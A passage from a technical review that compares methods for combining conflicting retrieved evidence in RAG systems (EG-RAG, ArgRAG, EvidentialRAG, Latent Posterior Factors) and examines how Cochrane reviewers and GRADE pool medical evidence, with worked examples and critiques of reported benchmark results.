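Combining plain RAG with graph search seems to work better than replacing one with the other. On MultiHop-RAG with the 70B model, giving the generator the results of both plain RAG and local graph search improved on the best single method by 6.4%. In *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026), a comparison of nine set-ups, the best of the three graph systems combined a ready-made graph with vector search, while a system that used only the graph scored below 0.2 on all four measures.

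### Maps of support and contradiction

A different kind of graph links sentences by whether they agree. Hong, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *EG-RAG*, presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, build one in four steps:

1. The system scores every retrieved sentence for similarity to the question. It keeps the top few overall and the best one from each document.
2. A classifier trained on pairs of sentences gives each pair a probability of support, contradiction or neutrality. The most likely label becomes the link between them.
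3. Each link gets a weight w = p · r₁ · r₂, where p is the probability of the label and r₁ and r₂ are the two sentences' similarities to the question.
4. Sentences joined by the same kind of link form a cluster, whose strength is the sum of its link weights. The generator receives the question, the documents and the clusters.

Hong and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, on conflicting contexts (FaithEval), and on a mixture of ambiguity, misinformation and noise (RAMDocs). The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. In MADAM-RAG, one agent per document takes part in a debate.

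| Model and method | FaithEval | HotpotQA | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain RAG | 25.7 | 62.4 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MADAM-RAG | 39.3 | 65.7 | 32.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, EG-RAG | 55.5 | 72.3 | 28.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, plain RAG | 31.9 | 72.7 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, MADAM-RAG | 48.5 | 73.6 | 32.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, EG-RAG | 67.2 | 78.4 | 31.1 |

The large gains on conflicting contexts are good evidence that pointing out contradictions helps a generator deal with them. Some of the gain may come from the EG-RAG prompt's instruction to output only the answer in a fixed format, which helps when only exact matches count.

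The debate system did better on RAMDocs, where false claims can outnumber true ones. This may be partly because EG-RAG's measure of strength increases with repetition. In the bridge example, suppose all four sentences have a similarity of 0.8 to the question and the classifier is 95% sure of every label. Each link then has a weight of 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.61. The three news items support one another, so they form a cluster with three links and a strength of 1.82. No other sentence supports the log, and a cluster needs at least two members, so the log's claim appears in no support cluster.

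The number of links also grows faster than the number of copies. Three copies produce three links and ten produce 45, so ten copies would have a strength of 27.4. The log does appear in a contradiction cluster with the news items, which could help the generator detect the conflict but not the shared origin. Hong and colleagues leave source reliability to future work.

### Argument graphs

In *EG-RAG*, the generator still interprets the clusters. An argument graph uses a formula for this step instead. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a claim is true by treating the claim and each retrieved passage as arguments. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it, and the system drops the irrelevant ones. The model then labels which of the remaining passages support or contradict one another. It has no further role unless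 every passage was irrelevant, in which case it answers from what it learned in training.

Every argument starts with a base score β of 0.5. The system then updates each argument's strength from its neighbours' strengths until the values settle:

strength = β + (1 − β) · h(E) − β · h(−E)

E is the total strength of an argument's supporters minus the total strength of its attackers. The function h(x) is x² / (1 + x²) for positive x and 0 otherwise, so it rises from 0 towards 1. If the claim's final strength is at least 0.5, the system labels it true.

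Zhu and colleagues use the example claim that coffee improves cognitive performance. Two supporting passages settle at 0.52 and 0.61 and a contradicting one at 0.39. E is therefore 0.74, h(E) is 0.35 and the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35, or about 0.68 (0.67 without intermediate rounding). A user who thinks the contradicting study is much better than the first supporting one can set the contradicting study's base score to 0.9 and the supporting study's to 0.1. The claim's strength then falls to 0.46 and the verdict changes. With flat context, a user can dispute the answer but has no such score to correct.

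The table shows percent accuracy with ten retrieved passages. PubHealth contains health claims, and RAGuard contains claims by US presidential candidates with evidence from Reddit, much of it misleading.

| Method | PubHealth, GPT-4o-mini | PubHealth, GPT-4.1-mini | RAGuard, GPT-4o-mini | RAGuard, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 84.0 | 83.8 | 77.1 | 72.5 |
| Plain RAG | 72.2 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 71.6 |
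| RAG with step-by-step reasoning | 74.9 | 64.7 | 75.5 | 71.9 |
| ArgRAG | 85.5 | 89.8 | 81.3 | 80.4 |

Plain RAG did worse than no retrieval, so the retrieved passages were often misleading. ArgRAG was the only RAG method that consistently beat the model's own memory. Its lead over memory on PubHealth was small for GPT-4o-mini and larger for GPT-4.1-mini. The 15-token limit on plain RAG's answers does not explain its poor results, since step-by-step reasoning with up to 4,096 tokens did little better.

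In a further test, using the retriever's scores as base scores worked worse than giving every argument 0.5. This fits the earlier point that relevance is a poor guide to reliability. But with equal base scores, the system starts without distinguishing more reliable sources from less reliable ones.

The formula gives a badly wrong result for the claim that the bridge was closed. The log supports the claim and contradicts the news items, which support one another and contradict both the log and the claim. The strengths settle at about 0.87 for each news item, 0.06 for the log and 0.07 for the claim, so the system would label the claim false. Setting the base scores to the correct reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 barely helps, as the claim still ends at 0.06.

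Merging the three copies into one argument corrects the verdict. With base scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the log's strength settles at 0.75, the press report's at 0.45 and the claim's at 0.54, which is enough for "true". The claim's strength is still far from the correct probability of 0.79 because strengths are not probabilities. The formula does not follow from Bayes' theorem. Zhu and colleagues chose it for properties such as ignoring a supporter with a strength of zero.

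### How EvidentialRAG combines claims

*EvidentialRAG* (July 2026) describes a system that assigns each passage a direction and an amount of evidence, and keeps a separate number for uncertainty. The system retrieves five passages and processes them in five steps.

To extract claims, a small model, Llama-3-8B, reads the question and each passage. It returns the claim, a standardised version of the answer, a short rationale and an evidence score of zero or more for each candidate answer. An irrelevant passage gets scores near zero. On 100 human-annotated passages, the extracted claims matched the annotations 91.4% of the time.

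The alignment step merges different wordings of the same answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and keeps incompatible answers separate. It also keeps answers separate when it is unclear whether they match.

**Belief masses.** The evidence scores define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. More evidence makes it narrower. The system converts the scores into beliefs and an uncertainty with the same formulas as *ERA*, with the number of candidate answers in place of *ERA*'s four situations. The bridge question has two candidate answers, so a log with an evidence score of 8 for "yes" gives a belief in "yes" of 8 / 10 = 0.8 and an uncertainty of 2 / 10 = 0.2.

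**Fusion with conflict transfer.** The system combines the passages one at a time, using a rule adapted from Dempster–Shafer theory. Call the two sets of numbers a and b, and write u for uncertainty. With two candidate answers, the rule first computes four quantities:

conflict K = a(yes) · b(no) + a(no) · b(yes)

support for yes = a(yes) · b(yes) + a(yes) · b(u) + a(u) · b(yes)

support for no = a(no) · b(no) + a(no) · b(u) + a(u) · b(no)

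joint ignorance h = a(u) · b(u)

These add up to 1. Arthur Dempster's classical rule discards the conflict K and rescales the rest, so it can give a very certain result even after a severe conflict. EvidentialRAG sets the new uncertainty to h + λK and divides the remainder between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their support. By default, λ is 0.6, so 60% of the conflict becomes uncertainty.

If the final uncertainty is below 0.35, the generator answers directly with the strongest claim. From 0.35 up to 0.65, it explains that the sources disagree. At 0.65 or above, it declines to give a definite answer.

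### The bridge in EvidentialRAG

The paper does not test the bridge example, but the formulas are easy to apply to it. Suppose the small model gives the log an evidence score of 8 for "yes" and each news item a score of 3 for "no". The belief in "no" from each news item is then 0.6, with an uncertainty of 0.4.

Combining the log with the first news item gives K = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The support is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for "yes" and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for "no", and h is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The new uncertainty is 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.37. The remaining 0.63 splits into 0.46 for "yes" and 0.17 for "no". The table continues the calculation and repeats it with the log last.

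| Passages combined | Log first: yes | no | uncertainty | Log last: yes | no | uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

With the log first or second, the uncertainty is 0.20, and with the log third it is 0.26. Both values are below the threshold, so the system answers "no" directly. The haulier would read that lorries could cross, with no mention of the official log. The system reports a conflict only when the log comes last, which raises the uncertainty to 0.46.

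The order matters because the rule turns conflict into uncertainty and then treats that uncertainty as ignorance. When the first news item contradicts the log, uncertainty rises to 0.37. When the second news item is added, the rule assigns 60% of this unassigned belief to "no", as if there were no earlier evidence on that part of the question. If the conflict comes last, no later passage can reassign the uncertainty it creates.

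Combining all four passages first and transferring the conflict once would give the log-last result in every order. The classical rule doesn't depend on order either, but it gives 0.75 for "no" and an uncertainty of only 0.05. *EvidentialRAG* computes the average conflict between pairs of passages, which is 0.24 for the bridge in any order, but uses it only as a diagnostic that doesn't affect the route.

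Fixing the order would not solve the problem of the copies, since "no" leads even when the log comes last. If the system merged the three copies into one report, the calculation would stop at the second row of the log-first columns. The system would then report a conflict and favour a closure by 0.46 to 0.17, which is a reasonable summary of the evidence.

The result doesn't depend much on the scores. A score of 8 corresponds to an expected probability of (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9, which is the log's reliability. A score of 3 corresponds to 0.8, which is higher than the press report's reliability of 0.7, while a score of 4/3 gives exactly 0.7. With that score and the log first, the system still answers "no" directly, with 0.43 for "no", 0.27 for "yes" and an uncertainty of 0.30. With the log last, it reports a conflict and favours "yes" by 0.30 to 0.28.

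A real run would probably favor the log less than this example does. *EvidentialRAG* lists as a limitation that it treats all retrieved passages as equally reliable. If every passage got a score of 8, the log-first calculation would give a belief of 0.91 in "no" and an uncertainty of 0.08.

### Results against Self-RAG and Corrective RAG

The main test uses part of the CRAG benchmark with deliberately unreliable or contradictory evidence. All four systems used the same retrieval collection and generator (Llama-3-70B), so the Self-RAG and Corrective RAG systems here are adaptations of the originals. A hallucination is a response with at least one claim that the evidence does not support. Conflict resolution is the share of conflicting cases in which the response recognised the disagreement and summarised both sides without overconfidence. All figures are percentages.

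| System | Hallucination | Conflict resolution | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 68.4 | 12.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-RAG | 52.1 | 28.4 | 18.4 |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3 | 35.2 | 25.1 |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8 | 51.2 | 39.2 |

EvidentialRAG also had the lowest expected calibration error, at 0.122 against 0.154 for Corrective RAG. On ordinary questions the two performed about equally, with exact-match scores on the CRAG benchmark of 53.8% for EvidentialRAG and 54.1% for Corrective RAG. EvidentialRAG took 2.1 seconds per question, compared with 3.5 for Corrective RAG and 1.2 for plain RAG.

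A language model judged the first two measures, and two people checked a sample of 200 responses from all the systems, which suggested that the judge was slightly too lenient. *EvidentialRAG* therefore raised its own hallucination rate from 33.1% to 34.8% and lowered its conflict resolution from 52.5% to 51.2%. It describes no such adjustment for the other three systems, so the table compares corrected figures with apparently uncorrected ones. The judge's original figures would give EvidentialRAG a slightly larger lead. The true lead could be larger or smaller than that, depending on whether the judge was more or less lenient towards the other systems.

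A bigger problem for the comparison is that EvidentialRAG's abstention rate was 14 points higher than Corrective RAG's. If abstentions contain no hallucinations, the hallucination rate among the remaining responses is 45.3 / 74.9 = 60% for Corrective RAG and 34.8 / 60.8 = 57% for EvidentialRAG. Most of the ten-point drop in hallucinations would then come from answering less often.

*EvidentialRAG* argues that the improvement does not come only from refusing more often, and some of its evidence supports this. A separate score for factual accuracy rose from 38.5 to 47.1. On MuSiQue, whose questions have no built-in conflicts, the system abstained on only 5.2%, against 12.5% for Corrective RAG, so it seems to refuse selectively. Raising the two routing thresholds to 0.50 and 0.80 also lowered both abstention, to 28.4%, and hallucination, to 32.1%. A drop in both is hard to explain by abstention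 alone, and it means the default thresholds were not the best for avoiding hallucinations.

Without routing, hallucination rose to 54.1%, worse than Self-RAG and Corrective RAG. Hallucination was 34.8% at λ = 0.6 and 35.2% at λ = 1, too close to separate, compared with 42.1% with no conflict transfer and 45.6% with the classical rule. For the bridge with the log last, λ = 1 would raise the uncertainty to 0.76, and the system would abstain.

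### Latent Posterior Factors

EvidentialRAG gets its evidence scores by asking a language model for them. Alege (2026), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, trains small networks to produce the numbers instead. The method, Latent Posterior Factors, answers questions with a fixed list of possible values, such as whether a company's tax compliance is low, medium or high. It looks up the stored evidence for that company and question, then takes four steps:

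1. A standard text model turns each piece of evidence into a vector. A trained encoder turns the vector into a mean and a standard deviation for each of 64 hidden numbers. Together these describe a range of possible codes for the text, called the encoder posterior. Clear evidence should produce a narrow range and ambiguous evidence a wide one.
2. The system draws several codes at random from this range. A second network, the decoder, turns each code into probabilities for low, medium and high, and the system averages them. The result is a soft factor. If four codes for the road authority's log gave "closed" probabilities of 0.93, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.87, the factor would be 0.90.
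3. Each factor gets a credibility weight, which is lower when the encoder's standard deviations are higher.
4. A sum-product network combines the factors with a prior. This is a structure of additions and multiplications from which a program can compute exact probabilities. With a single unknown, it amounts to multiplying the prior by all the factors, with each factor raised to the power of its weight, and rescaling the results to add up to one.

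With weights of 1 and an even prior, the last step is the log-odds sum for independent reports. This method is therefore the only one in this group whose formula would give correct probabilities for independent sources, provided the factors were right. It also records the evidence, factors and weights behind every answer.

A second version replaces the sum-product network with trained networks that score each piece of evidence for quality and each pair for consistency. It reached 91.1% accuracy on the main task, compared with 97.8% for the version with the explicit formula.

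### How strong the evidence for the method is

The 97.8% comes from a test on 135 invented companies. BERT, an older language model trained for the task, scored 97.0% in the same table, a difference of one company. The error analysis lists three errors for the method, but the breakdown by class shows five, which would put it behind BERT. The benefit of combining evidence on this task is clearer, as accuracy rose from 79.3% with one piece of evidence to 97.0% with five.

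Seven of the eight subject areas use program-generated data with about five pieces of evidence per case. Average accuracy across all eight was 99.3%, against 98.6% for the best alternative in each. The abstract describes the results as averages over 15 random seeds, which set a network's random starting point, but the table behind these accuracy figures reports the best seed for each subject. Choosing the best of many runs raises a score even if the method is no better, and this effect could easily be as large as the 0.7-point gap.

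FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, is the only real test set. Alege reports a score of 99.7% on it in the results but 92.3% in the introduction. Averaging the encoded evidence also scored 99.7%, so the explicit formula did not improve the result on FEVER.

Alege also compared the method with four large language models on 50 of the company questions. The models were between 93.9% and 98.0% accurate without training for the task, but their expected calibration errors were around 80%, compared with 1.4% for Latent Posterior Factors. Alege attributes this to severe overconfidence, which cannot be right, because a model that is correct 98% of the time can overstate its accuracy by at most two points. An error of 80% would mean that the models' stated confidence was far too low, or that the program misread it.

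The audit trail has a similar problem. One published record concerns a company whose true compliance level was high. Three pieces of evidence favoured "high", with weights of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.88, and two favoured "medium", with weights of 0.78 and 0.81. Multiplying the published factors, with their weights, favours "high" by about 14 to 1, and a plain weighted average also favours "high", but the recorded answer is "medium", with a probability of 0.58. Either the record is wrong or the system did not follow the published method. Readers can detect this discrepancy only because the record lists the numbers, which is an advantage of explicit fusion even when it goes wrong.

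### Encoder variance and the reliability of a source

The credibility weights measure how sure the encoder is about what a text means, not how reliable its source is. A false statement in plain words can produce a narrow range of codes and a high weight, while a careful report full of qualifications may get a low one. The system's database stores each item's source and a separate credibility score, but the weight formula uses only the encoder's standard deviations.

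The weights also did little in the experiments. Alege varied a parameter α that controls how strongly uncertain evidence loses weight. Calibration was best at α = 0.1, where the average weight was 0.98, which left the evidence almost unweighted. At α = 5, the average weight fell to 0.37 and the calibration error rose to 61%. The published formula, 1 / (1 + exp(α · mean σ)), where σ is the encoder's standard deviation, cannot give weights above 0.5, so the experiments must have used a different one.

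In the bridge example, the log and the news items are all short, definite statements, so their weights would probably be similar. Any difference between 0.9 and 0.7 would have to come from the factors. The decoder could learn such a difference only if texts worded like official logs were right more often in its training data.

Even perfect factors would not be enough, because Alege assumes that pieces of evidence are independent once the true answer is fixed. With factors of 0.9 for the log and 0.7 for each of the three news items, and all weights set to 1, the method counts the same press report three times and gives a 41% probability of a closure. The audit record would not reveal the error, because it would list four separate pieces of evidence, each with a sensible factor.

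## Medical evidence reviews as a test of both approaches

When medical reviewers combine sources, they already weight them explicitly and state their doubts. In a systematic review, they search for every study that meets preset criteria, judge how well each was run, and combine the results. Cochrane, an international non-profit, publishes thousands of these reviews. They are a hard test for language models because each conclusion depends on how reliable the studies are, how much doubt remains and how far the studies support one another. The reviews also record how experts judged all three.

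### How reviewers pool results

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano et al., 2025) reproduces a calculation from a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines. The calculation combines two trials of the vaccine Shanchol, with 168,540 participants and two years of follow-up. Each trial produced a risk ratio, which is the share of vaccinated people who caught cholera divided by the share of people on placebo who did. A ratio of 1 means the vaccine made no difference, and 0.24 means a 76% lower risk.

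| Trial | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Log of the ratio | Standard error | Weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya 2013 | 0.24 | 0.19 to 0.30 | −1.43 | 0.11 | 50.8 |
| Qadri 2015 | 0.55 | 0.41 to 0.74 | −0.60 | 0.15 | 49.2 |
| Pooled estimate | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.81 | −1.02 | 0.41 | 100 |

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the log ratio. The confidence interval turns it into a range, and about 95% of ranges calculated this way contain the true effect. The pooled estimate is a weighted average:

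pooled log ratio = Σ wᵢ · ln RRᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (SEᵢ² + τ²)

RRᵢ is the risk ratio in trial i, SEᵢ is its standard error, and τ² estimates how much the true effect varies between trials. With two trials, the usual estimate is τ² = (0.83² − 0.11² − 0.15²) / 2 = 0.33, where 0.83 is the difference between the log risk ratios. The weights are then 2.95 and 2.86, the weighted average of the log risk ratios is −1.02, and the pooled risk ratio is 0.36.

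This fusion rule widens the pooled interval when trials disagree. Here the interval is wider than either trial's own because the two results differ by far more than chance would explain. If the reviewers had assumed that both trials measured exactly the same effect (τ² = 0), the interval would have been 0.27 to 0.38, which is misleadingly narrow.

Reviewers also link all the papers on a trial so that they count it only once. Entering the Bhattacharya trial twice would change the pooled ratio to 0.31 and narrow the interval to 0.19–0.50.

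However, a poorly run trial gets the same weight as a well-run one with the same standard error. Reviewers account for the difference in quality afterwards, in a separate rating.

### GRADE and the reasons for doubt

Cochrane makes that rating with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Each rating covers all the evidence on one outcome, such as deaths or side effects. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low, as Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 2*. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons, which Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) set out in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*.

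| Reason | What reviewers look for | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how the studies were run | Reliability |
| Indirectness | Patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question | Relevance |
| Imprecision | Few events, or an interval that allows different conclusions | Residual uncertainty |
| Inconsistency | Unexplained disagreement between studies | Support from several studies |
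| Publication bias | Signs that some results never appeared in print | Support from several studies |

Reviewers can also raise the rating, mainly for observational studies. The Italian *Guidelines on diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease* list the reasons: a large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and the likely influence of confounding that the studies did not remove, as when the treated patients were sicker to begin with and still did better.

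The rating also depends on what the reviewers want to be certain of. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia, where trials found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Reviewers who ask whether the drugs save any lives would not lower the rating for imprecision, because the whole interval shows a benefit. They would lower it if they ask whether the drugs save at least 10 lives per 1,000, because the true figure could be 6.

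### One row of a published table

Cochrane reviews present these judgements in a summary-of-findings table, with a row for each of up to seven outcomes. Schünemann and colleagues include a table on probiotics for children taking antibiotics. This is its row on diarrhoea in children over five:

| Children (studies) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Risk without probiotics | Risk with probiotics | Certainty |
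|---|---|---|---|---|
| 624 (4) | 0.81 (0.53 to 1.21) | 11.2% | 9% (5.9% to 13.6%) | Low |

Multiplying the 11.2% risk without probiotics by the risk ratio of 0.81 gives a risk of about 9% with them. The number of trials and children and the pooled ratio reflect support from several studies. The reviewers did not lower the rating for inconsistency.

The reviewers address reliability in a footnote to the rating, where they record a high risk of bias because the trials lost track of many children. Residual uncertainty appears in the interval, which runs from a large benefit to a modest harm, and in the rating, which the reviewers lowered again for imprecision. The row's conclusion is that probiotics "may" decrease diarrhoea. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* lists the standard wording: a treatment "reduces" a risk at high certainty, "probably reduces" it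 at moderate certainty and "may reduce" it at low certainty, while at very low certainty its effects are "very uncertain".

The row for children under five covers seven trials and 1,474 children, with a risk ratio of 0.41 and an interval of 0.29 to 0.55. Its rating is moderate because the reviewers had the same concern about bias but none about imprecision. A reader can therefore see that more participants would help with the older children but would not fix the loss to follow-up. A single confidence percentage would not distinguish between these two problems. However, a GRADE rating is not a probability, so "low" cannot go into a calculation like the one that gave 79% for the bridge.

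### Models reading the same studies

Polzak and colleagues tested whether language models reach the reviewers' conclusions from flat context. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions drawn from 100 Cochrane reviews. For each question, 24 models received the abstracts or full text of the studies the reviewers had used, so retrieval errors could not affect the results. The models had to choose whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with a treatment, whether the effect was uncertain, or whether the data were insufficient.

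The best model, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 agreed on 60.4%. There were 53 questions that every model got wrong. Medical training did not help, and neither did increasing a model's size beyond 70 billion parameters.

Accuracy fell as the certainty of the evidence fell, and the models did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect". For example, reviewers judged one trial of daily Covid testing in schools inconclusive because many test results were missing and the interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 reported an interval of 0.75 to 1.22 from the same trial and answered "no difference". Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism towards weak studies. This probably explains part of the pattern, but the two answers that express a lack of knowledge are also correct more often when the evidence is weak, so a model that tends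 to avoid those answers would also do worse there.

A prompt that told models to grade each study before answering did not fix the problem. It mainly helped the weakest models and lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20%. The prompt may have failed because it ranked evidence mostly by type of study. Reviews of treatments consist largely of randomised trials, which would all get similar grades. GRADE's reasons for doubting evidence, however, mostly concern differences among trials.

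DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of the questions where every study on its own pointed to the reviewers' answer and on 41% where none did. This comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 also judged what each study pointed to. The 41% still suggests that the model could sometimes work out from several studies what it could not get from any one of them.

### The order of conflicting documents

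The order of the documents matters for medical questions too. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) used 920 yes-or-no health questions from the TREC health misinformation tests, each with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. The study tested six open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on five versions of the context.

| Context | Average accuracy (%) | Expected calibration error |
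|---|---|---|
| No document | 82.4 | 0.151 |
| Correct page only | 91.6 | 0.057 |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5 | 0.456 |
| Correct page, then incorrect page | 82.5 | 0.084 |
| Incorrect page, then correct page | 71.4 | 0.168 |

Reversing the order of the two pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. Every model did better with the correct page first, so the first page had more influence. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, however, a false document misled models more when it came last. The difference may come from the prompts, the length of the pages or the models. Because the more influential position varies, a system cannot solve the problem by always putting its best source in the same place.

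Han, Lan and Kilicoglu also trained a small classifier to predict when a model would be confidently wrong. They averaged its prediction with the model's own confidence to decide which questions to answer. When the incorrect page came first and the target was to answer half the questions, accuracy on the answered questions was 10.4 points higher than with confidence alone. The gain depended on training a separate classifier for each version of the context. A classifier trained on other versions did worse than confidence alone, and in real use no one knows in advance which pages are wrong.

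### Agents that search for the studies themselves

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder task of finding the studies on the web and writing the conclusion. The main test used 268 Cochrane reviews published after the models' training data ended. A program split each agent's conclusion into single facts, and a language model compared them with the review. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions. Recall is the share of the facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the agent covered. The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1.

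OpenAI's o3-deep-research, the best agent in the main comparison, scored 0.508 when it could open the Cochrane review and 0.337 when the experimenters blocked access to the review. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 with the review blocked. The reviewers' own conclusion scored 0.95 when submitted as an answer.

The scores somewhat understate how well the agents did, because the judge model saw only the review's abstract and plain-language summary and could count a true detail from the body as unsupported. Two doctors who checked facts against the full reviews agreed with each other only 69% of the time. But many errors were more serious than an unsupported detail. Depending on the system, between 44.8% and 84.0% of conclusions in the main comparison contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. In a sample of 20 runs, 18 went wrong when the agent combined the evidence, for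 example by overstating the certainty of findings that reviewers had rated very uncertain.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) has a similar design and uses Cochrane conclusions published since July 2026. It warns that agreement with these conclusions does not show that a model is safe for clinical use.

### Asking models for the grade

A system could ask a model to state how strong the evidence for a claim is. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested this on 22 open models with 3,093 claims, each assigned one of four evidence grades. The models' stated grades were right 22% of the time, while a simple classifier that read their hidden states was right 47% of the time. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models' hidden states contain information about the strength of evidence that the models don't express.

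The gap is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "low" would have been right for 1,501 of the claims, or 49%. A fairer measure, the AUROC, was about 0.72 for the classifier, which is clearly better than chance. But the signal came mostly from the wording of the claims and did not carry over to other grading schemes. The models also received only the claims, not the studies behind them, and reviewers could not apply GRADE to a claim alone either. The result is a good reason not to ask a model for a grade without giving it the evidence, but it does not show how well models grade when they have the studies.

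### Models extract, formulas pool

In newer systems, a language model reads the papers and makes the judgements that need context, and ordinary statistical software pools the results. In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the errors at each step, using 102 published reviews as a benchmark. They compared their system with others, including the general-purpose agent Codex and the pipeline described in *meta-pipe* (2026). The table gives results for three of the systems, in percent, with human annotations as the reference.

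| Step | MetaRigor | Codex | meta-pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial results extracted correctly | 87.2 | 84.6 | 40.5 |
| Agreement on each type of bias | 71.3 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| Results at high risk of bias that the system caught | 69.2 | 30.8 | 7.7 |
| Agreement on each GRADE reason | 80.2 | 62.2 | 57.8 |

The better systems are more accurate at extraction than at the other steps, but extraction errors add up across trials. If a system gets each trial right 87.2% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get all four trials in the probiotics row right only 58% of the time. The figures for high risk of bias are less certain because there appear to have been only about 13 such results, judging by the percentages.

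Extraction errors are typically real numbers taken from the wrong place. *meta-pipe* lists reading the wrong table, confusing groups of patients and picking the wrong main outcome. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, one agent extracted deaths in hospital from a stroke trial instead of deaths within 90 days. The risk ratio hardly changed (0.93 in both cases), but the risk of death without the treatment fell from 42% to 25%. Checking the pooled ratio would miss this error, even though it would badly distort the absolute risks, which patients care about most. For another trial, *meta-pipe* reported 58 bad outcomes in the treated group instead of 36, which would make the trial's risk ratio 1.6 times too high. The software would then pool the wrong number without warning.

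Rereading the source paper helps models extract results accurately. In an example from *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked once to extract twelve rows of results from a lung cancer trial, and it made errors in eight and left out two. A system of several agents running the same model, which proposed values and then reread the paper to correct them, got every row right. This is a single trial chosen as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of the average error rate. On a larger scale, *SciLitBench* (2026) also reports that models extract evidence incompletely, although they rarely miss relevant papers in screening.

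The pooled results can still come close to published ones. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) reports a difference of 0.12 in Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. A g of 0.2 conventionally counts as a small effect, so a difference of 0.12 could matter when the true effect is small. In *LUMEN* (2026), the pooled estimates for selected outcomes all had the same direction as the published ones, and in one subject area they were within 1%.

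For the GRADE rating, Xie and colleagues let the model judge four of the reasons for lowering certainty, while a program applies fixed rules to imprecision. The program then requires the total deduction to fall between the largest single deduction and the sum of all deductions, up to three levels. In the probiotics row, where bias and imprecision each had a one-level deduction, the model could take off one level or two in total. It would take off one if it judged that both reasons described the same problem.

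Explicit rules helped. When Xie and colleagues let the model make some of the decisions that programmed rules had made, the system caught 15.4% of the results at high risk of bias, down from 69.2%, and agreement on the GRADE reasons fell from 80.2% to 68.8%. This is better evidence for the rules than the comparison with Codex, which may also reflect differences between the underlying models. *GUIDE* (2026) describes another safeguard, in which two agents rate the evidence separately and experts settle any disagreement.

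### What the structure costs

A systematic review takes 67 weeks on average, according to earlier research that Polzak and colleagues cite. A table with seven outcomes requires 35 judgements on the GRADE reasons alone, and reporting guidelines recommend that at least two people extract the data independently. Automation reduces the time a lot. In *LUMEN*, the median machine time was about four hours for screening titles and abstracts and about one hour for extraction. But people still have to check the results, and *meta-pipe* requires human review of the bias ratings.

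The cost is easier to justify for a question that thousands of doctors will ask than for one about a bridge on a single day. Reviews also go out of date. Cochrane re-evaluates the literature every two years, according to Jung and colleagues, while a RAG system can find a trial published last week.

### What the structure leaves out

Pooling requires several measurements of the same effect, so it cannot represent an argument that links different facts, like the one in the earlier wind example. In medicine, the equivalent is reasoning from mechanism, such as inferring that two drugs will interact because one blocks the enzyme that breaks down the other. None of GRADE's reasons for lowering or raising a rating is about mechanism, and the grading prompt that Polzak and colleagues used put mechanistic studies on the lowest level. Reviewers can still use biology to judge indirectness, for example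 whether a result in adults applies to children, but the table would show only the resulting grade and perhaps a footnote. A generator that reads the papers as flat context can follow the argument itself, although the tests described here do not measure how well.

The structure also handles a single decisive study poorly. When trials disagree strongly, the pooling formula gives them nearly equal weights, whatever their precision. If the Bhattacharya trial had been eleven times as precise, with a standard error of 0.01, its weight would have risen only from 50.8% to 51.6%. If one trial is right and the other has a hidden flaw, the average falls between their results and doesn't accurately describe either.

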